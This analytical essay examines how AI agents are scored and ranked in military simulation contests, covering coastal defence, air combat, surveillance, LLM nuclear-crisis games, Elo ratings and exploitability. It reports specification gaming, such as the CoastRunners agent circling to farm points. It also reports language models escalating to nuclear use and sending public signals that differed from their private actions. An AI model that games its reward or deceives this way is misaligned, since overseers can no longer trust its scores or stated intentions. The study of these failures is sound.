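No value for a leftover missile is neutral, because the right one depends on what happens after the match. If the war ends with this landing, leftover missiles are worth nothing and A clearly did better, since it protected more. If another landing force arrives the next morning before any resupply, A has three missiles left and B has 28. An organiser could avoid some of the guesswork by simulating the next morning too, which takes more computing time but shows how much the saved missiles help in the second fight.

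Another drawback of adding up penalties is that the fifth boat ashore carries the same penalty as the first. If four boatloads are enough to hold the beach, B has lost the coast, and it is hard to see why 28 unused missiles should make it the winner. Scoring agents first on whether they stopped the landing, and using unused missiles only to separate those that did, would fix this but produce more ties.

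The weights affect the attacker too. Suppose the organiser gives the attacker one point for every penalty point the defender collects, with *w* at 3. Getting the defender to fire 37 interceptors then earns the attacker 111 points, as much as putting 11 boats ashore. An attacking agent could score well by sending waves of decoys and making few landings. Real attackers also wear down the defender's stock, but normally so that they can land afterwards.

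### Air combat

Air forces have long used the exchange ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down divided by the number of own aircraft lost. It is easy to compute and explain but works poorly in small fights. If a team in a four-against-four battle loses no aircraft, its ratio is undefined whether it shot down one enemy aircraft or all four.

Averaging exchange ratios across fights can make them more misleading. Suppose Red shoots down four aircraft and loses one in the first fight, then shoots down one and loses four in the second. Red's ratios are 4 and 0.25, and Blue has the same ratios in reverse order, so both average about 2.1. Each side appears to shoot down more than two aircraft for every one it loses, although both shot down five and lost five. Adding up all the kills and losses before dividing gives the correct ratio of 1. An organiser who publishes an "average exchange ratio"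 should therefore explain how it was calculated.

The exchange ratio also doesn't measure whether the mission succeeded. Fighters escorting bombers can shoot down three enemies without loss, but if they chase those enemies too far, a fourth can destroy the bombers. Their ratio would still be better than that of escorts that lost two aircraft but got every bomber to its target.

An organiser could score only the mission, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is closer to what a commander wants, but each match yields so little information that the organiser needs many more matches to tell two agents apart. It also makes training harder, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long flight has trouble learning which of its thousands of commands helped. Designers therefore tend to add points for intermediate steps, such as closing in on an enemy.

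Scoring also needs to weight a side's own losses, and the right weight depends on whether the aircraft are crewed. Losing a crewed fighter may mean losing a pilot, whereas an air force may buy uncrewed aircraft partly so that it can risk them. The same agent could therefore be too cautious for one aircraft and too reckless for the other. AI Fight Club has not disclosed its metrics, so it is unclear whether its first event favoured cautious or risk-taking agents.

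### Surveillance

Surveillance doesn't require shooting, so a score has to describe how much one side knows. Common candidates are the area covered, the revisit time (how long before a sensor looks at the same place again), the time a target is in track, and the number of false tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of where one object is and where it is heading. A false track is one that doesn't correspond to a real object.

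The larger the area a sensor watches, the longer it takes to return to each spot. A sensor that can search 10,000 square kilometres a minute takes an hour to search 600,000. If the agent watches only a tenth of that area, it can look at every spot in it every six minutes, but it misses whatever sails through the other nine tenths.

An average revisit time can also mislead. Suppose two agents each look at a harbour 12 times a day. One looks every two hours. The other takes all 12 looks at five-minute intervals and then ignores the harbour for 23 hours and 5 minutes. The average gap is two hours in both cases. But a ship that arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, and its expected wait until the next look is

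(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²) / 2(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

where the *g*s are the lengths of the gaps. This comes to one hour for the agent with regular looks and about 11 hours for the other. A commander who worries about ships slipping out of harbour would want the longest gap in the score, or this expected wait, rather than the average gap.

Scoring time in track rewards an agent for declaring a track at every brief sensor signal. In another invented case with ten real ships, an eager agent tracks nine of them and reports 40 false tracks, while a cautious one tracks seven and reports two false tracks. The eager agent wins if only tracks of real ships count. But if an aircraft has to check each contact, the eager agent's reports require 49 flights to find nine ships, while the cautious agent's require nine flights to find seven. Tracks can also jump from one ship to another when two ships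 pass close together, so an agent can appear to have held its target all day when it spent the afternoon following a fishing boat.

A head-to-head version must also score the hiding side, which is awkward. A fleet that stays in port with its radars off may be very hard to track at sea, but it achieves nothing. The organiser has to give the hider a task, such as delivering cargo, and then weigh the cargo delivered against the time the opponent spent tracking the fleet.

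### Points the designer did not mean to give

Specification gaming occurs when an agent earns points in a way the designer did not intend. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which gives players points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with these points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

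The designers had assumed that a high score and a good race went together. This was roughly true for human players, who usually want to finish a race, but the agent had only the points to guide it.

The invented coastal defence has the same weakness if the organiser sets the weights carelessly. At eight points per interceptor, agent A's penalty rises to 336. An agent that never fires, loses all six sites and lets all 20 boats ashore has a penalty of 320, so it beats agent A. Few organisers would miss this, but in a simulation with dozens of weapons and a long list of point values, an agent that trains through millions of fights has far more chances to find such a gap than the people who wrote the list.

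It isn't always clear what counts as gaming a score. Heron's head-on attacks exploited a formula that APL had written and published, and they might be sensible in a war. Watching the matches as well as reading the scores is a useful precaution, because it reveals behaviour that the scores can hide, such as a burning boat going round in circles.

### Fleets in a German simulator

These choices affect conclusions about naval tactics in GhostPlay@SEA, a large German project that uses a simulated sea battle to develop tactics for AI-controlled forces. *First test* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the partners carried out more than 5,000 runs. They combined uncrewed surface vessels, reconnaissance drones and attack drones with crewed systems, and varied the equipment and weapons between scenarios. Several agents coordinated their tasks and were supposed to keep working as a group when communication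 was poor. An AI also commanded the opposing side and could adapt and develop its own tactics. *Are You REDy?*, an article on the wider GhostPlay project, describes these self-learning opponents as the project's distinguishing feature.

The partners presented their results in Berlin on 5 November 2026. hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) lists them as the AI company 21strategies, Helmut Schmidt University, TKMS Atlas Elektronik, Hensoldt, Rheinmetall and Borchert Consulting & Research. According to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), the results depended less on the number or quality of individual platforms than on how well their capabilities worked together. Tactics from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually lost to tactics from specialised agents.

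The finding about integration is plausible. A drone that can see a target but cannot pass on its position is of little use to a boat with missiles. But comparing the effects of numbers and integration depends heavily on how far the experimenters varied each. If a fleet grows from eight boats to ten while coordination goes from none to perfect, coordination will look more important, but if the fleet grows from eight boats to 80, numbers could look more important. The comparison also depends on how they scored a run, because a score that deducts points for every lost boat will favour small, well-coordinated fleets more than one based only on whether the enemy got past. Monroy's account includes neither the ranges nor the scoring rule.

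The people behind the project already had a view on the matter. *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, argues in its title that success takes tactics and not just mass. Brandlhuber is the chief technology officer of 21strategies, which has an obvious interest in showing that coordination software matters. The result may well be right, but other groups should test it in a simulator that the partners did not build.

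The defeat of the language models is less surprising, because specialised agents have practised in the simulator, while a language model trained mostly on text has no experience of it unless someone trains it there. The result is good evidence against using a language model to plan a sea battle in that simulator, but weaker evidence for ranking the two approaches in general.

*Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025), an earlier study from the same project, shows in more detail what can go wrong. It examined AI tactics for an attacking red side and a defending blue side. Livsey (2025) describes the scenario in a naval journal review, also titled *Thinking Before Sinking*. A blue frigate escorts a tanker past red fast attack craft, and an AI agent controls each vessel and learns from repeated runs. The red boats learned not to chase the target in a single group, and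 the frigate learned to manoeuvre aggressively and fire at the more threatening boats first.

Livsey was impressed that this worked at all, but not by the seamanship. The frigate had a gun, a few short-range weapons and apparently no missiles, so competent attackers should have sunk it from a distance. The red agents did not, because they took little account of the range of their own weapons. One boat with a 150-mile missile came so close that the frigate's short-range guns destroyed it. Livsey thought a student warfare officer would have clearly failed for most of the runs.

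Monroy concludes from the project's report that a purely defensive posture often failed, and that early, coordinated attacks made the blue side much more successful. Attacking early probably works against boats that sail into gun range for no good reason. The rules also favoured whichever side fired first, and Livsey could not work out what rules of engagement the agents followed or what the political consequences would have been. A navy that fires first on approaching boats may start a war. If the score contains no penalty for that, an agent will learn to fire early, and more runs will not change this.

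### A tournament of nuclear crises

The gap between winning and behaving well is widest in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. The scenarios included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns.

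Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal declaring what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

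Every game had a winner. Most were won by knockout, and the rest were decided on the balance at the end. The win–loss records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins–losses overall | 8–4 | 6–6 | 4–8 |
| Without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| With a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
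| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude has the best result in the top row, but it also used tactical nuclear weapons most often. GPT-5.2 looks average in that row because its results differed sharply between open-ended games and those with a deadline. Against rivals, it lost every open-ended game and won three quarters of its deadline games. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look weak and relatively harmless.

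One deadline game shows how this happened. For 18 turns GPT-5.2 acted with restraint against Gemini, often doing less than it had threatened. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as limited to military targets. The accident rule then raised this to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just noted that GPT-5.2 often didn't follow through on its threats, and had predicted a conventional attack. The table appears to count the game as a win for GPT-5.2, worth the same as a win in which no nuclear weapons were used.

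In 329 turns of play, the models never chose any of the eight options for giving way, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Threats did not work well. The other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

Published counts of nuclear use differ, partly because they count different things. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and displays of force, in 95 per cent of games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in War on the Rocks, cites him as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent. The table gives percentages for each model, which are consistent with each model playing 14 sides, 12 against rivals and both sides of the game against itself. If so, models used tactical nuclear weapons on 32 of the 42 sides played. At least 16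 of the 21 games must then have included nuclear use by one or both sides, and 20 games, or 95 per cent, is possible. Far fewer games ended in all-out nuclear war, which neither the 95 per cent figure nor the table measures.

Even the count of all-out wars is hard to interpret. According to the main text, only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents that escalated its already extreme choices. Some footnotes in the same paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war itself. Readers who want to know what the model was willing to do need to know which account is right, and they can't tell from a log that records only the final action. Since the table evidently includes accidents in its bottom row, it may include some in the rows above as well.

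### How much the tournament says about real crises

The strongest reason for caution is that the game may have produced the escalation. War on the Rocks describes a rival experiment in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they could set their own aims, and still did so after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once Red had the explicit aim of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The article suggests that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' character. It contrasts this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts that contain a lot of coercion and deterrence theory but few examples of de-escalation.

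The article acknowledges that a few runs of three set-ups cannot decide between these explanations. Its game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, either of which could have affected the results. Players had no assigned goals at first, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. A list with many options for nuclear escalation may suggest to a model that the aim of the game is to escalate.

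Payne's set-up gives further reasons for doubt. Each model received a description of the leader it was playing, and one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable. Gemini's talk of unpredictability as a weapon may therefore come partly from its instructions, and Claude said similar things in the same role. The instructions can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 never adopted unpredictability as a strategy. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so the paper cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Six games per pair is also a small sample from which to infer a model's personality.

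None of these objections justifies scoring agents on wins alone. If the game's objective does cause the escalation, whoever writes that objective has even more influence over what an agent does, and more reason to record nuclear use separately from victory. The tournament is good evidence that these three models could behave very differently when a crisis is framed differently, but poor evidence of how often any AI system would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

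Comparisons with human players could help, but they are scarce and easy to misread. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), cited by Payne, used the right design for the question by giving language models and national security experts the same decisions in a US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not adjust sensibly to different kinds of opponent.

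*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives formed the Blue team. An off-the-shelf ChatGPT model played Russia, with instructions to weigh strategic priorities, institutional pressures and the risk of escalation on every turn before responding. Such a game can give officers practice against an opponent that reasons differently from their colleagues. But the people and the model represented different countries and had different aims and instructions, so any of these could explain a difference in aggression between the two sides.

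Payne's tournament had no human players. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, which is true, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders expected real deaths, while people who play wargames know that nobody will die. To find out whether the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would be, researchers would need to have people play the same game, with the same list of moves and the same deadline.

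## Rankings: what a win says about relative strength

Even under a sensible scoring rule, a win does not necessarily mean that an agent is the strongest entrant or would usually beat the others again. An agent can win a short match by luck, and sometimes no entrant is strongest because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### How many fights it takes

Falco beat its human opponent 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials. This result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 48 per cent to 100 per cent. That range is a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The lower end is about 48 per cent because an agent with a 0.478 probability of winning each fight has a 2.5 per cent chance of winning five in a row (0.478⁵ ≈ 0.025), and 2.5 per cent is the usual cut-off at each end of the interval.

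The score alone therefore does not quite rule out an even match. The fights are much clearer evidence that Falco was stronger, since the pilot never managed a valid shot. Falco's 16–4 score against Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN in the final is stronger evidence than its score against the pilot, with an interval for its win rate of about 56 to 94 per cent.

For longer matches, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of fights won and *n* is the number of fights. Halving it takes four times as many fights.

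| Fights | Margin of error for a win rate near 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point |

These figures hold only if the fights are independent. Two agents that make no random choices will repeat the same fight if they start from the same positions, so an organiser has to vary the positions to learn anything from a second run.

Very small numerical differences can also change the winner, and a win decided that way is little evidence of which agent is better. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a later and longer account of PHANG-MAN, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report that the agent sometimes won a fight on one type of graphics processor and lost the same fight on another. The processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding, and these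 differences built up over fifty commands a second. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimals during training.

### Lockheed Martin's choice of agent

The same article describes how Lockheed Martin chose between 13 closely matched versions of its agent, only one of which it could submit to the finals. Each version fought each of three opponents 100 times, playing both sides of 50 starting situations. The opponents were an early version called agent 1 and two of PHANG-MAN's component policies, the conservative shooter and the aggressive shooter. The team picked them because they resembled earlier versions of rival teams' agents.

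It submitted agent 9b, which had the best total of wins minus losses. Agent 11b came second.

| Opponent | Agent 9b, wins–losses | Difference | Agent 11b, wins–losses | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 64–15 | +49 | 61–14 | +47 |
| Conservative shooter | 62–26 | +36 | 61–18 | +43 |
| Aggressive shooter | 65–16 | +49 | 62–26 | +36 |
| Total | 191–57 | +134 | 184–58 | +126 |

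Whether a gap of 8 means anything depends on the standard error, which is how much a total would typically change if the team ran all 300 fights again. Each fight adds +1, 0 or −1, so the variance of one fight is the share of fights that had a winner, minus the square of the average score per fight. For agent 9b this is 248/300 − (134/300)², or about 0.63. Over 300 independent fights the variance is 188, so the standard error, its square root, is about 14 points, and it is about the same for agent 11b.

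The gap of 8 between the two agents is less than half its standard error, which is √(14² + 14²), or about 20. If the agents were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about two times in three, so the table doesn't show which one is stronger.

The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because both agents probably faced the same 50 starting situations. If so, some of the luck in those situations affected both agents and cancels out. Checking this would require the result of every fight, but the article gives only totals.

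The ranking also depends on which opponents are included. Without the aggressive shooter, agent 11b leads by 90 to 85. The table doesn't show which set of opponents was more like the teams PHANG-MAN was about to meet.

Submitting 9b was still a reasonable choice, because the team had to submit something and 9b had the highest score. The table also shows real progress, since agent 1 scored only +52 and the gap of 82 is about four standard errors. But the highest of 13 uncertain scores is probably due partly to luck, so 9b's +134 is likely to overestimate its strength.

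### One number per agent

With many entrants, an organiser needs a way to combine the results of different matches. The most common one is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo invented for chess players. Each competitor gets a number, and if *a* and *b* are the ratings of A and B, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Under the Elo system, a player has a predicted 50 per cent chance of beating an equally rated opponent, 64 per cent with a lead of 100 points, and 91 per cent with a lead of 400. After each game, the player's rating changes by *K* × (result − predicted chance), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3.

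Elo ratings take little compute and work well when strength is roughly one-dimensional. DeMay and colleagues used them in AlphaDogfight to estimate the skill of the practice opponents that APL trained by self-play.

Wins can't rank competitors that beat each other in a cycle. For example, three agents might play one another in pairs, each dividing six companies of troops among three beaches. The agent with more troops on a beach takes it, and the agent that takes two beaches wins. Agent A sends 4, 1 and 1 companies, agent B sends 3, 3 and 0, and agent C sends 2, 2 and 2. A beats B on the first and third beaches, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. These results are non-transitive, so there is no sensible way to say which agent is strongest.

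Suppose the three agents vary their plans a little, so that each wins only 70 per cent of its games against the one it usually beats. If every pair plays 100 games, each agent wins 100 of its 200 games. All three get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts a 50 per cent chance in every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points each time. More games will not help, because the ratings already fit each agent's total wins perfectly.

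*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact condition for Elo to work. For any three agents, the logarithms of the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A must add up to zero. In the 70 per cent cycle, each logarithm is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so they add up to 2.54.

Three Go programs, two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen, formed a cycle in which each beat one of the others. The AlphaGo version that relied on a network for evaluating positions won 70 per cent of its games against the version that relied on a network for suggesting moves. The move-suggesting version won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the position-evaluating version. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

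Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent extra numbers that describe its style, so the prediction can depend on how two styles interact. With two extra numbers per agent, it predicted the right favourite every time. But extra numbers nearly always improve the fit to existing results, so predicting games that had not yet been played would be a better test.

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) describes Kendall and Smith's standard measure of cycles, which counts the groups of three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If there are none, the results fit a single ranking. A round robin of eight teams contains 56 groups of three, of which at most 20 can be cycles. If coin tosses decided every match, about 14 would be cycles, so a few cycles after short matches may be noise. APL's article gives the scores of AlphaDogfight's knockout matches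 but not those of its 28 round-robin pairings, so readers cannot count the cycles.

### The draw and the entry list

Cycles make the result of a bracket depend on the draw. A four-team bracket could include the three agents in the 70 per cent cycle and a weak agent, D, that always loses. If A draws D, it reaches the final, where it faces B 70 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent of the time. A has a 70 per cent chance of beating B and a 30 per cent chance of beating C, so its chance of the title is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. B and C have 21 per cent each. If B or C drew D instead, that agent would have the 58 per cent chance.

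Even without a cycle, the best entrant often fails to win a bracket. An agent that beats every rival 70 per cent of the time is clearly the strongest, but it has only a 34 per cent chance of winning the three straight matches that an eight-team bracket requires. Longer matches improve its chances. Seeding, which places teams in the bracket according to earlier results, makes the draw less random. After its round robin, AlphaDogfight seeded the top four so that first played fourth and second played third. AI Fight Club's published format is also a bracket, so its result will be better evidence of relative strength if the organisers publish how they made the draw.

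A round robin has no bracket, but its result depends on which systems enter. Suppose C's makers enter a second copy of C in place of D. Each pair plays 100 games, and the two copies split theirs evenly.

| Agent | Wins out of 300 | Elo rating relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 130 | −35 |
| B | 170 | +35 |
| C | 150 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 150 | 0 |

B now wins the tournament without having improved, because the agent it usually beats has entered twice. Elo ratings give B a 60 per cent chance of beating A, although A actually beats B 70 per cent of the time. Near-copies can arise by accident when teams train against the same practice opponents or a company enters two versions of one design. This is a practical concern for AI Fight Club, where one participant may have entered more than one team in the first event.

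An AI agent's placing can depend heavily on the field and the format. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used several methods to rank agents in a contest set in social situations. One agent came eighth in the full field under a voting method called Ranked Pairs, but first under all four methods when the six finalists played with each other. The two stages were different tests, so the voting method does not explain the whole change. The agent's final Elo lead over the runner-up was 23 points, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of the time.

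### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies of an agent from distorting a ranking. The method uses the agents' match results to set up a second, imaginary game. Two people each pick an agent, and each receives the natural logarithm of the odds that their agent beats the other. The payoff is +0.85 for an agent that wins 70 per cent of the time, −0.85 for one that wins 30 per cent, and 0 for an even match.

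Someone who always picks A will lose to someone who always picks C. Picking at random is safer, with probabilities chosen so that no opposing pick can do better than break even. When both people do this, neither can gain by changing plan, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average payoff against that random plan.

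This is the payoff matrix for the cycle with the duplicated agent. Each row shows an agent's payoffs against the agents in the columns.

| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Simple average | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.21 | 0 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.21 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

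Without the copy, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third. With the copy, A and B keep their thirds, and C and its copy get a sixth each. A's Nash average is therefore 0.85 × ⅓ − 0.85 × ⅙ − 0.85 × ⅙ = 0. The Nash average correctly shows a four-way tie, whereas the simple average puts B ahead.

Under this method, if one agent beats every other more often than not, the equilibrium is always to choose that agent, so everyone else's score depends only on how they did against this champion. An agent that loses narrowly to the champion and heavily to everyone else could come second. Most of the results would not affect the ranking.

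Something similar happens when the method weights tasks as well as agents. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published scores for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Simple averages had suggested that the best programs outperformed humans, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first place, because the method gave more weight to games that the programs found hard. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. If a military buyer needs a product mostly for routine patrol, a ranking that rests on the two hardest scenarios may favour the wrong one.

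A slight change in the results can also cause a large change in the equilibrium. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change moves it from an even split between two agents to a single agent. Since every entry in a real matrix comes from a limited number of fights, a few lucky wins could decide which agents count as the best. They acknowledge this, and add that the method is only as good as the set of agents and tasks it uses.

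### Where cycles are likely

How much of this matters in practice depends on how common cycles are among the agents people would enter. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that cycles are most common at middling strength. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle because many styles counter one another, and narrow again near the top.

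Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. Testing every strategy is impossible, since even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷. For most games, they sampled about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random choices, including some that tried to lose. After playing the agents against each other, they found the equilibrium, set aside the agents in it as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. The middle groups were the largest. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess from an online platform, so the pattern is not only due to how Czarnecki and colleagues built their agents.

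Long games provably contain enormous cycles of strategies. Go has at least one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses strategies that recognize each other by their opening moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prepared list. No team would enter such an agent, so the sampled games are better evidence about tournaments than the proof is.

If military simulations have the same shape, an organiser can put more trust in a ranking of mature agents than in one from a contest's first year, when most entrants are still mediocre. But one of the paper's exceptions is Blotto, the military game behind the three beaches above, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. Its cycles grow wider as play improves, because an opponent can beat any predictable division of forces. A coastal defence scenario in which each side splits its forces between several landing sites may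 well behave more like Blotto than like chess. Nobody seems to have measured this for any scenario that AI Fight Club has announced.

### Newer ways to rank agents

Much of the recent work borrows from voting theory. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) proposes a method that searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest observed comparisons. Unlike Elo, it guarantees first place to an agent that beats every other agent more often than not. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55 per cent of the time, and Y beats Z 95 per cent of the time. Over 100 games per pair, Y has 140 wins to X's 110, so Elo ranks Y first even though Y loses to X more often than it wins. Which ranking is better depends on the opponents the buyer expects. A navy that expects one strong enemy would want X, while one that mostly meets weak raiders might prefer Y.

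Finding the exact ranking is slow. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 16 candidates can be put in about 21 trillion orders. It therefore uses the soft version, which gives each candidate a rating and replaces the count of contradictions with a smooth penalty that a computer can reduce step by step. Voting methods usually ignore margins, so a 51–49 win counts the same as a 99–1 win.

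*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection against copies to games with more than two players and to games in which one side's gain is not simply the other's loss. In its method, a hypothetical mediator recommends a strategy to every player. A strategy's rating is the average amount a player would gain by ignoring the recommendation and always using that strategy. The method chooses the recommendations that make the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the process for the remaining strategies. No rating can be above zero, and the best strategies have ratings closest to zero.

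The rating method of Marris and colleagues would suit a contest with attackers, defenders and scenarios, since each of the three could count as a player. But the method needs a result for every combination. Eight attackers, eight defenders and 20 scenarios make 1,280 combinations, or 128,000 fights at 100 fights each. Marris and colleagues prove that their ratings have desirable properties, but say there is no general measure of how good a rating is.

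*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) replaces a single ranking with an estimated equilibrium for each context, and treats every agent in that equilibrium as a winner. In a military contest, one set of agents might win at air combat and another at surveillance, which is probably what a buyer wants to know. But each context usually has results for only a few of the agents, so the method has to estimate the rest.

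### A standing competition

Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which large language models play games against each other, applies several of these lessons outside the military. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first three games: chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and deception. The entrants were leading models as of February 2026. Every pair of models plays under the same conditions in a full round robin, and the analysis uses those results. The platform also stages brackets, but only to present the results to the public.

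In chess, each pair plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, and Elo-style ratings summarise the results. A model that offers four illegal moves in a row loses the game, so the ratings measure the ability to follow the rules as well as skill. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297 and OpenAI's o3 with 1009. The 28-point gap between the two Gemini models corresponds to a win rate of 54 per cent, which is far too small a lead for 40 games to confirm. The 288-point gap between Flash and o3 corresponds to 84 per cent, and 40 games are easily enough to distinguish that from an even match.

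Poker involves much more luck, so each pair of models plays 20,000 hands. Each of 10,000 deals is played twice, with the models' cards and seats swapped, so that neither can win simply by getting better cards. Lockheed Martin did the same with its 50 starting situations.

Google owns Kaggle and made the models that took the top two places in chess, so it has an interest in the result, as Lockheed Martin does in AI Fight Club. Unlike Lockheed Martin, Kaggle has published the ratings, the number of games and the code that runs them, so a sceptical competitor can rerun the matches.

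## Robustness: whether a champion withstands an opponent that studies it

With enough matches, a round robin can show which entrant is strongest, but an enemy in a war doesn't have to fight like any of them and may have spent months looking for the champion's weak points.

When Clark said that AI Fight Club would find the "most robust" models, he could have meant three things. The champion might beat everyone who entered. It might withstand the best opponent that the rules allow, including one built purely to beat it. Or it might keep working when an enemy ignores the rules, for example by jamming its radar or tampering with its software. Tournament results are direct evidence only of the first, and the other two each need a separate test.

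### Exploitability

Game theorists have an exact measure of how an agent would do against the best legal opponent. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(π, σ) be the average result for an agent with policy π against an opponent with policy σ, where either policy may include random choices. The value of the game, *v*, is the best average result that any agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does:

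*v* = max over π of [ min over σ of *u*(π, σ) ]

The exploitability of an agent is the gap between this value and the agent's own worst case:

exploitability of π = *v* − min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

An invented example shows how a tournament can reward a highly exploitable agent. A defender has enough missiles to guard only one of two beaches, northern or southern. The attacker lands at one of them without knowing which the defender chose. The table gives the defender's chance of stopping the landing.

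| | Attacker lands north | Attacker lands south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender guards north | 90% | 20% |
| Defender guards south | 30% | 80% |

A defender that picks at random, guarding the north five times in 12, stops 55 per cent of landings wherever the attacker goes. No defender can guarantee more, because an attacker that chooses where to land by tossing a fair coin holds every defender to 55 per cent. Game theorists call this figure the value of the game.

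Suppose ten attackers enter a tournament. Nine always land in the north, perhaps because they all trained on the same practice scenario, and the tenth always lands in the south.

| Defender | Tournament average | Worst case | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guards north | 83% | 20% | 35 points |
| Picks at random, 5 in 12 north | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Always guards south | 35% | 30% | 25 points |

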